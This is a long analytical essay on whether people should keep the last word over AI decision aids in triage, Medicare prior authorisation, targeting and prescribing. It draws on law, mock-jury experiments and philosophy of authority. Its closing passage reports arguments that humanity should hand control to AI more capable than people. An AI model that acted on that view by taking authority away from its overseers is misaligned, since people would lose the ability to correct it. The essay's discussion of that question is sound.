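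These duties don't yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a regulation extending the deadlines took effect on 27 July 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as many medical devices.

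### Can the doctor check the reasoning?

US law takes a different approach, using the doctor's ability to check a recommendation to decide which software needs a regulator's scrutiny. A 2016 law exempts some decision aids from regulation as medical devices, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which ones. The software must meet four criteria:

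1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it did in testing. The software should also point out any missing patient information. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, however well it is explained, because the professional probably won't have time to review the explanation. Software that uses clinical guidelines to list treatment options for a patient with kidney failure can therefore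 qualify for the exemption, but not software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate treatment.

The triage score in the emergency department would therefore remain under FDA oversight. This seems sensible, since a regulator can test the software in advance and the doctor has only ninety seconds. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

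The FDA reasons that urgency increases automation bias, citing a single conference paper from 2004. Newer evidence is mixed. Pathologists relied more on an AI's estimate under a ten-second countdown, but the Copenhagen dispatchers were also in a hurry and disregarded correct alerts. The rule doesn't depend on which way people err, though, because someone without time to review a recommendation can't tell whether to accept or reject it.

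The FDA's 2026 guidance is more relaxed about software that recommends a single option. The agency won't enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But when the software narrows the list to one antibiotic, a doctor may not think of another.

The fourth criterion also applies to the software's design, not the doctor's behaviour, so an exempt aid doesn't become a medical device if a doctor never opens the explanation. Whether she should have opened it becomes a legal question only if a patient is harmed and sues.

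### Denials that need a clinician's signature

Some US states regulate the human decision, at least when a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Texas forbids companies that review treatment requests from letting an automated system make a denial, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent medical judgement.

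These laws restrict denials but not approvals. A patient wrongly denied treatment usually suffers more than one whose insurer pays for unnecessary treatment, but an unnecessary operation can also do harm.

State insurance laws generally don't bind Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. On 1 January 2026, Medicare began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the pilot, private technology companies use AI to help review requests for more than a dozen treatments, including steroid injections for back pain and some knee surgery. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the companies review the claim before Medicare pays.

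The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, defends it in *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. CMS says the pilot targets treatments with a history of fraud or overuse and excludes emergency care. The pilot aims to approve valid requests automatically, usually within 72 hours, while a clinician with relevant expertise reviews every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a reviewer, and patients can appeal denied claims.

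Medicare three times refused a steroid injection to Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*). After the third refusal, he learned that AI had been involved and concluded that there was no person at the other end. The state medical association's policy director said patients had waited four weeks or more. Some doctors and patients called the Medicare trial "horrendous" (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

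Magnuson's account may be accurate even if the government's rule was followed. If the software recommended a denial and a clinician signed it after a brief look, a person formally made the decision, but the software's recommendation may have largely determined it. CMS's public answers don't specify how long a clinician must spend on a case, or whether they should form an opinion before seeing the recommendation.

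The companies also have a financial interest in denials. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, Hanson cites a Government Accountability Office finding that their pay depends on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. CMS says it audits decisions, penalises inaccurate ones and takes back the payment when a patient wins an appeal. If a company wrongly denies 100 requests and 20 of those patients appeal and win, it loses its payment for those 20 denials but keeps it for the other 80, unless an audit catches them.

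The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued and obtained records that give some support to the complaints. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Lena Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages showing widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. According to Hanson, a later batch includes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. CMS therefore noticed problems within weeks, but only after patients had begun to wait.

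*His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. Like an override rate, the number of denials alone doesn't show how well the reviews work, because some patients who were denied may have avoided a useless procedure. To find out, CMS would need independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of both denials and approvals.

### The duty to verify a target

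The law of war requires whoever decides on an attack to check the target, but it doesn't reserve that decision for any particular profession. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a school or another normally civilian building for military purposes, Article 52 requires them to presume that it is civilian.

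More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to verify binding on every state as customary law. The US military's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

The duty applies to planners as well as to the commander who gives final approval. This is appropriate for decisions made with software, because an analyst or planner may have settled the decision before the commander sees it.

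Feasibility depends on the time and information available, so better software could make the duty more demanding. A commander in a sudden war may reasonably skip comparing every entry on a target list with recent satellite images if that takes months, but skipping it is much harder to excuse if software can do it in an hour. The time available for each check also depends on the number of targets. An officer with 86 seconds for each of 1,000 fixed sites may be unable to check them properly, but that time limit results from someone's decision to strike 1,000 sites that day.

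The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has said in UN talks that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person doesn't need to control the weapon manually. A commander might exercise enough judgement by choosing where and when to activate a missile defence system, even if nobody approves each shot.

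The directive covers weapon systems, and software that only helps planners compile a target list doesn't clearly count as one. The military may therefore need a special review before it can field a drone that selects its own target, but may not need one for a database that a commander uses to decide to bomb the same target.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have a similar gap. Their drafts concern weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention, so a system would fall outside that definition if a person approved each strike after a 20-second look. Government experts have met since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines. Their latest mandate was to agree on elements of a possible instrument and report to a review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.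 No treaty specifically about autonomous weapons is in force.

A supplier may also try to limit how armed forces use its AI. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes conflicting rulings. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. It accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier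 that insists on limits, so they don't settle whether the limits are a good idea. A supplier's refusal could prevent some misuse, but it would also give a say in military decisions to a company that voters can't remove.

### Can a rule about oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they do badly, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. An oversight rule can therefore make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt without making it safer, and the government can blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

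The danger is greatest for systems that nobody would accept without a human reviewer. Suppose a hospital would reject triage software that wrongly sends home 50 patients in 1,000, but buys it because the vendor promises that a nurse will review every case. If the nurse catches only 5 of the 50 errors, 45 patients are still wrongly sent home, far more than the hospital expected when it bought the software. Whether patients are worse off than before depends on how many mistakes staff made without it.

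IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the economist Johannes Walter making a similar complaint, that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". A law could require an organisation to prove, before it uses the system, that its reviewers catch errors. Green proposed something like this. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

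Medicare could run such a test on its pilot by giving the companies' clinicians 200 valid requests that the software has marked for denial, mixed with 200 that should be denied. If the clinicians approve 150 of the valid requests and 10 of the others, their review is clearly catching wrong denials. If they approve 10 of each, their overrides, like Brandt's, are unrelated to whether the advice was right.

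Such proof has limits, because clinicians who know about the test may take more care than usual, and results from the first month may not hold after a year of routine work. A regulator would have to repeat the test without warning and decide how many missed errors are too many. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, which leaves room for such a standard but doesn't set one.

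### Who takes the blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. Holding someone responsible for a machine's behaviour is normally fair only if they could have known what it would do and had some control over it. A machine that learns from experience can change its behaviour in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict. If it then causes harm, it may be unfair to blame either of them, and there is no point in blaming the machine.

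The argument is strongest for machines that act alone. With a decision aid, somebody still approved the harmful action, and other people chose the software, set its thresholds and decided how many cases each reviewer would handle. Perhaps none of them could have predicted the particular error, but a hospital that buys software with a known 5% error rate can predict that some errors will occur.

Even without AI, a mistaken attack in war can leave nobody criminally liable. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who honestly mistakes a school for a military depot usually hasn't committed one, even if the mistake was careless. If the commander trusted an analyst, who trusted an old database entry, a court may be unable to convict anyone. The state can still owe compensation, and the armed forces can discipline their own members.

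In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened, and so protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised. Public accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

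These ideas are compatible, because a situation in which nobody is responsible can lead to one in which somebody gets too much of the blame. If responsibility is spread among a vendor, a manager and a regulator, it is much easier to blame the doctor whose name is on the chart. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

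Sometimes the nearest person does deserve the blame. A doctor who had plenty of time and could see that a patient was grey, but sent him home because of a low score, has made an ordinary mistake. The term "crumple zone" describes cases where someone is blamed for more than they controlled, so investigators need to find out how much control the person had.

### What mock juries think of doctors who disagree with AI

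Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and few precedents involve AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published one such study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Bettelheim reports. More than 1,300 people considered two invented lawsuits against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed in one case and a lung cancer in the other, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

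The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI either missed the abnormality too or correctly flagged it, and some jurors also learned how often the AI made mistakes. The table shows how many jurors sided with the patient in four of the versions, using figures from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) and Brown University.

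| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was 15 to 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI than when there was no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not significantly protect the radiologist. Jurors who learned the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to the radiologist, including when the AI had flagged the abnormality.

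The jurors may have been fair, since a radiologist who ignores a correct warning has missed a chance that a radiologist without AI never had. But whether she was careless depends on how many of the earlier warnings were false, and most jurors didn't have that information. They also knew from the start that the patient had a bleed. The experiment had no cases where the radiologist rightly rejected a false alarm, since nobody would have sued.

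In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, everyone read that the AI had flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had missed it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty if she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she looked both before and after. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the second reading protected only the radiologist. In practice, a second reading might also catch some bleeds, but it takes time that she could spend on other patients.

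In an earlier experiment on treatment advice, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 US adults read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added members of the German public and German doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, instead of lay juries.

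| Average rating | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Unusual dose, AI agreed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, AI disagreed | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

In 2020, Americans rated a doctor's choice of either dose about 1.2 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. By 2023 the difference was only about 0.4 points. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the overall pattern held, but the AI's support seems to have affected ratings much less in 2023. This may be because people had grown more familiar with AI's mistakes, though the two groups of participants may also have differed in other ways.

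In all of these experiments, the participants read short descriptions and didn't hear opposing experts or argue with other jurors. Participants in the dosage studies rated how reasonable a decision was, and most ratings were above the scale's midpoint, so a lower rating doesn't mean the doctor would have lost in court. But doctors and their insurers may act on the risk of liability before any court has confirmed it.

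### How liability gives the machine more authority

Suppose software flags 60 of 1,000 head scans for possible bleeding, 10 correctly and 50 wrongly. Using her own judgement, a radiologist orders further tests for 9 of the 10 patients with bleeds and 5 of the 50 without. Then a colleague loses a lawsuit after dismissing a correct flag, and the radiologist starts ordering tests for everyone the software flags. She catches one more bleed and orders 45 more unnecessary tests.

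She still has formal authority over every test. But her opinion no longer affects which of these 60 patients are tested, while removing the flag from any patient she thinks is healthy would cancel that patient's test. The threat of a lawsuit has moved effective authority to the software, though the hospital's rules haven't changed. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays for them.

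Finding one more bleed could still justify 45 scans, just as recognising one more cardiac arrest seemed to justify 28 extra ambulance responses in Copenhagen. Fear of liability can correct under-reliance on the software, but it may push the radiologist just as hard when the software is poor. If the software flagged 500 healthy patients instead of 50, she could still lose a lawsuit over the one real bleed she dismissed, unless the jury learned how often its flags were false.

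The legal pressure to follow the AI is also uneven. In the mock trials, jurors were no more willing to excuse a radiologist for missing a bleed when the AI had missed it too, at least when they didn't know its error rate. A radiologist therefore has a strong legal reason to act on a flag but little legal reason to trust an all-clear. This kind of liability should lead to more tests rather than more missed disease. Advice against treatment could have a different effect, since a doctor who treats anyway and harms the patient has also gone against the software.

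Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A complete shield would remove clinicians' fear of liability for dismissing a flag, but it would also remove one reason to look carefully before following one. Disclosing error rates has less of a downside, because radiologists need those figures to decide whether to believe a flag, and juries need them to judge whether a radiologist was careless.

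## Should a person keep the last word when the machine is more often right?

Doctors who follow an aid because they fear a lawsuit may still be doing what is best for their patients, if the aid is better at the task than they are. Some people would go further and let the aid decide. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People should minimise wrongful deaths.
2. In some tasks, an aid working alone makes fewer fatal mistakes than a person using it.
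3. In those tasks, therefore, the aid should decide.

Some evidence supports the second premise, though it comes from tests in which no lives were at stake. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher on written cases than the doctors who used it. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when the AI was better than people, adding a person made the results worse on average.

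But this argument moves from premises about mistakes and deaths to a conclusion about authority, and being right more often doesn't normally give anyone authority. Nurses don't take orders from a retired surgeon in the waiting room, even though she may be a better judge of chest pain than the doctor on duty.

### Can software have authority?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how being right could justify authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *normal justification thesis*, is that a directive binds a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by relying on her own judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr (2019) applied this test to government decisions made with AI.

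The doctor in the emergency department already has a reason to give the last bed to the patient who needs it most. If she would do that more often by following the triage score, the score passes Raz's test. Raz also required that getting the right answer matter more than deciding for oneself. Most people would agree that it does when assigning an emergency bed. But a cancer patient choosing between a longer life and a less painful one may want to decide for herself, even if software could predict which option she would regret less.

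A score may not be a directive at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a theoretical authority, whose judgement is a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. Its example of theoretical authority is a doctor's diagnosis, and a triage score seems to be the same kind of thing. "Give the bed to whoever has the highest score" is a directive, but it comes from the hospital's managers. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) adds that in law, authority always depends on a rule that confers the power.

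The software's accuracy might justify the managers' rule, but the managers are the ones exercising authority. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that people should exercise power in an institution only if they have the authority to do so there. An engineer at a software company who decides how to rank a hospital's patients usually has no such authority.

Raz holds that people must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but it seems reasonable for decision aids. A doctor who seldom learns what happened to her patients can't tell from experience whether the aid's score is better than her own judgment, so the hospital would have to test both and show her the results.

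### Should the doctor's own opinion still count?

Raz thought that a directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being one more thing to weigh. The argument for applying this to AI is that someone who mixes her own opinion with that of a more reliable source will usually be less accurate than if she had copied the source. Lange (2025) disagrees in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, arguing that people should weigh an AI's output together with their other evidence.

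Obeying the aid and weighing its answer against the doctors' judgment often lead to the same decision. Suppose an aid answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and each doctor 85%, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the aid and the doctors make mistakes independently. If one doctor disagrees with the aid, the aid is still right about 77% of the time, so both approaches favor its answer. If two doctors disagree with it, the chance that it is right falls to about 37%, and obeying it would be a mistake.

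Lange would have people defer to a proven aid by default, with four exceptions:

- The question lies outside the area in which the aid has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the aid is biased or keeps making errors.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- The user knows something that the aid has probably not taken into account.

The last exception explains why a doctor may have a better reason to overrule software than a dispatcher does. The doctor can see that the man in bay 5 is grey, but the triage software uses only vital signs and blood results. A dispatcher in Copenhagen who heard that a patient was breathing had no such advantage, because the software had processed the same call. But few dispatchers would think about this during an emergency, and Lange's rule works only if people recognise the exceptions.

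*Against Deference to Authority* makes a similar proposal about obeying the state. It argues that obeying out of an automatic habit that people can break is likely to lead to better outcomes than letting the state's directives replace their own reasons. A nurse could likewise follow a dosing aid by habit but stop when it recommends ten times the usual dose.

### What an accuracy figure can hide

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that looks for myeloma, a blood cancer, by classifying bone marrow cells. Plasma cells, which matter for the diagnosis, may make up only 1% to 15% of the sample. If 50 of 1,000 cells are plasma cells, a program that labels none of them as plasma cells can still be 95% accurate, even though it is useless for diagnosis.

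Experts also disagree about which cells count as plasma cells, and the diagnosis depends partly on whether those cells make up at least 10% of the total. A program trained on one expert's labels learns that expert's version of the standard. Gitau points out that a program that scores 94% against the same expert's labels isn't necessarily right about 94% of patients.

An average error rate can also hide errors that every copy of the software shares. If doctors miss a condition in 5% of the patients who have it and an aid misses it in 3%, then among 10,000 such patients the doctors miss 500 and the aid misses 300. If each patient then sees a second doctor, and the doctors make their mistakes independently, both doctors will miss the condition in only 25 patients. A second hospital that uses the same aid on the same test results will miss the same 300.

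Real doctors also share some mistakes because they learn from the same textbooks, so the true gap would be smaller. One advantage of shared errors is that once someone discovers what the aid is missing, the vendor can correct it in every hospital, which nobody can do with doctors.

An aid that makes fewer errors than doctors can start making more when unfamiliar cases become common. Suppose an aid is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, while doctors using it are wrong in 5% and 8%. When one case in 20 is unfamiliar, the aid alone does better, with 3.4% errors against about 5.2%. If an epidemic of a new disease makes one case in five unfamiliar, the aid alone does worse, with 7.6% against 5.6%. If a hospital had given the aid the last word a few months before the epidemic, the second premise would have been true at the time of that decision and false once the epidemic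 began.

Before the epidemic, the best arrangement would have been to let the aid decide the ordinary cases and doctors the unfamiliar ones, with an error rate of only 2.3%. Gitau favours software that gives no answer when its confidence is low. That would help, but modern systems often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so the aid would still decide some unfamiliar cases.

### Who chose the cut-off?

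A hospital that knew everything about an aid's errors would still have to decide how to use it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate overnight, and the triage software flags everyone whose score reaches a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Deteriorating patients flagged | Deteriorating patients missed | False alarms | Patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 89.5% |
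| 40 | 47 | 3 | 285 | 71.2% |

With the cut-off at 60 rather than 40, the software is right far more often but misses more than three times as many deteriorating patients. Lowering it to 40 finds seven more of these patients but causes 190 more false alarms, about 27 for each extra patient found. If each false alarm takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, the extra alarms take nearly 32 hours away from other patients.

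The lower cut-off is better only if missing a patient is more than 27 times as bad as a false alarm. Every cut-off implies a judgement of this kind. If the score is an accurate probability and the hospital flags everyone with at least a chance *p* of deteriorating, it treats a missed patient as (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as bad as a false alarm. That is 9 times as bad at a cut-off of 10%, and 49 times as bad at 2%.

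Somebody chose the number, even if they thought of it as a technical setting. Perhaps an engineer picked 60 because it was the most accurate setting she tried. She would then have had more effective authority over the seven patients than the doctor on duty, who never saw a flag. Ji similarly describes choosing targets and categories for such systems as partly a decision about values.

Doctronic faces a choice like this in Utah, where its software handles requests to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs under an agreement with the state. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months and passed the rest to physicians, who called 31% of those referrals "overly cautious". One founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

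Out of 100 requests, that makes about nine needless referrals. There were also about two recommended renewals that no reviewing physician found appropriate. Tuning the system to make fewer needless referrals would probably lead it to recommend more of these renewals. Patients and the state's medical board have at least as much right as the company to decide how many doubtful renewals are worth accepting to avoid one delay.

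### Is it worse if a machine decides to kill?

Under the first premise, only the total number of wrongful deaths matters. An aid could reduce these deaths from 100 a year to 80 while raising them from 20 to 35 among patients from one minority. Many people would reject that trade-off, or at least want a say in it.

Some critics of autonomous weapons object to machines deciding to kill even if fewer people die overall. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, suggested this objection in a 2013 report. He argued that a machine that selects a person to kill treats them as an object, since nobody has considered whether this human being should die, and that the victim can't appeal to anyone's humanity. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued in 2012 that killing someone lawfully requires human judgement, much as a criminal trial does, so states have a duty not to delegate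 that judgement to a machine, however accurate it is.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that a victim's dignity doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine does the killing. An artillery crew firing at a map coordinate doesn't consider each person standing there either, and a soldier may kill out of hatred. Amanda Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, advised their opponents in 2019 not to rely on dignity alone.

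The disagreement is hardest to avoid when machines would kill fewer people by mistake. If officers choosing targets would mistakenly kill 80 civilians and machines would kill 50, a defender of Heyns's argument has to accept 30 more deaths so that people make the decisions. He could answer that saving lives doesn't justify some wrongs, just as surgeons may not kill one patient to save five with his organs. But that patient is killed for the benefit of others, whereas the machines might make every civilian in the war zone safer. A civilian who didn't know whether she would be among the dead would have a good reason to choose the machines.

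The dignity argument also gives little support to the way people may be approving strikes now. If an officer spent 20 seconds confirming only that a target marked by Lavender was a man, as one source told +972 Magazine, then no one considered that man as an individual, and by Heyns's standard the officer's approval did little to respect his dignity.

### Reasons, consent and appeal

Few patients would object on grounds of dignity to software finding a tumour. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar accepts that people can sometimes rely on medical guidance that nobody can explain. Researchers can check its accuracy in trials, patients have grounds for trust, and the guidance serves the patient's own interests. He argues that these features are often missing when institutions use software to exercise power over people.

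Software that reads a patient's heart trace is used for that patient's benefit, but when software gives a bed to the woman in bay 2 instead of the man in bay 5, he loses out even if the choice is correct. He therefore has a stronger claim to know which facts counted against him. He might also spot a mistake that nobody else would, such as a blood pressure reading that belongs to another patient. If staff have only ninety seconds to decide, they may have to explain the decision afterwards, when the explanation can still help him get the next bed.

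Consent limits what any expert may decide. A competent adult can refuse an operation even if the surgeon is certain to be right about it, so greater accuracy wouldn't give a machine the last word over her body either. Consent is less useful for allocating a hospital bed, since a patient's objection to being denied one doesn't make another available. He can reasonably ask to appeal to someone who will examine him again, because running the same software on the same data would only repeat the answer.

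### Obeying the machine after Überlingen

Pilots already give software priority over a human controller in one kind of emergency. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system on their plane told them to climb, while the system on the cargo plane told its crew to descend.

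The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the system, so both planes descended. They collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren. German investigators found that the rules on collision-avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow the system even when a controller says the opposite.

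The rule is close to what Raz had in mind, because the pilot isn't supposed to weigh the system's instruction against the controller's. But pilots may depart from the system's instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft.

Pilots also have a reason to obey a collision-avoidance system that is no better a judge than they are. The systems on the two planes communicate so that one crew climbs and the other descends, whereas two excellent pilots using their own judgement could both descend. If each crew obeys 90% of the time, independently of the other, both will obey in only 81% of encounters, so each crew's freedom to disagree puts the other plane at risk.

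Two pilots avoiding a collision must make opposite choices at the same moment, but a doctor assigning a bed doesn't need to coordinate with a stranger in this way. Obeying a false collision warning also does little harm, since the plane only changes height briefly. Everyone on both planes wants the same thing. With an air strike on a fixed site, however, there is usually time to check, following a wrong recommendation kills people, and the people at the site have no say in the rule.

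### Utah's prescribing software

Utah is testing whether software can take over a decision gradually. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

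1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For the next 500 or so, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

The software can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance. It doesn't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

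During the first stage, a person has to approve each prescription before the patient receives it, but from the second stage on, this approval isn't required. For an acne cream this is a fairly small change, because a physician who finds a mistake the next day can tell the patient to stop using it. For a drug that dissolves blood clots in a stroke patient, a review the next day could come too late.

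The stages also provide evidence before the software gets more authority, but 100 patients are too few to rule out rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistakes among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and even after 600 patients it could be as high as about 0.5%. A rate of 0.5% may be good enough for acne, but it would be a poor basis for extending the method to more dangerous drugs.

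Later reviews will find rare errors slowly. Doctronic, which has a similar three-stage plan, intends to check 10% of cases in its second stage. If one prescription in 500 were seriously wrong, its reviewers would see an average of one such error for every 5,000 prescriptions.

Agreement rates can also make software look better than it is. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but clinicians who see a recommendation before forming their own opinion may anchor on it. In Doctronic's pilot, the first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, which raised the figure to 97%. The second review could not have lowered the figure, because it left out the renewals that the first physician had accepted.

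About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the partnership only after the software was in use. Board members did help develop the Nolla pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

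Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he would like to include patients aged 13 and older and sees promise in radiology and in treating influenza. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, warned about this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She said people approve one use of AI and "pretty quickly" end up with far more of it in healthcare than they had envisioned.

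Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and other parties, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides some protection. Nolla can't offer services outside its approved proposal unless all parties sign an amendment. It also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the software's output causes, which makes a responsibility gap less likely.

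### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about a much broader version of the same question. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI far more intelligent than people. The reasoning she described resembles the argument from accuracy in holding that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

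Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had spoken in February about AI and "life-critical" decisions. Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over", but also that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

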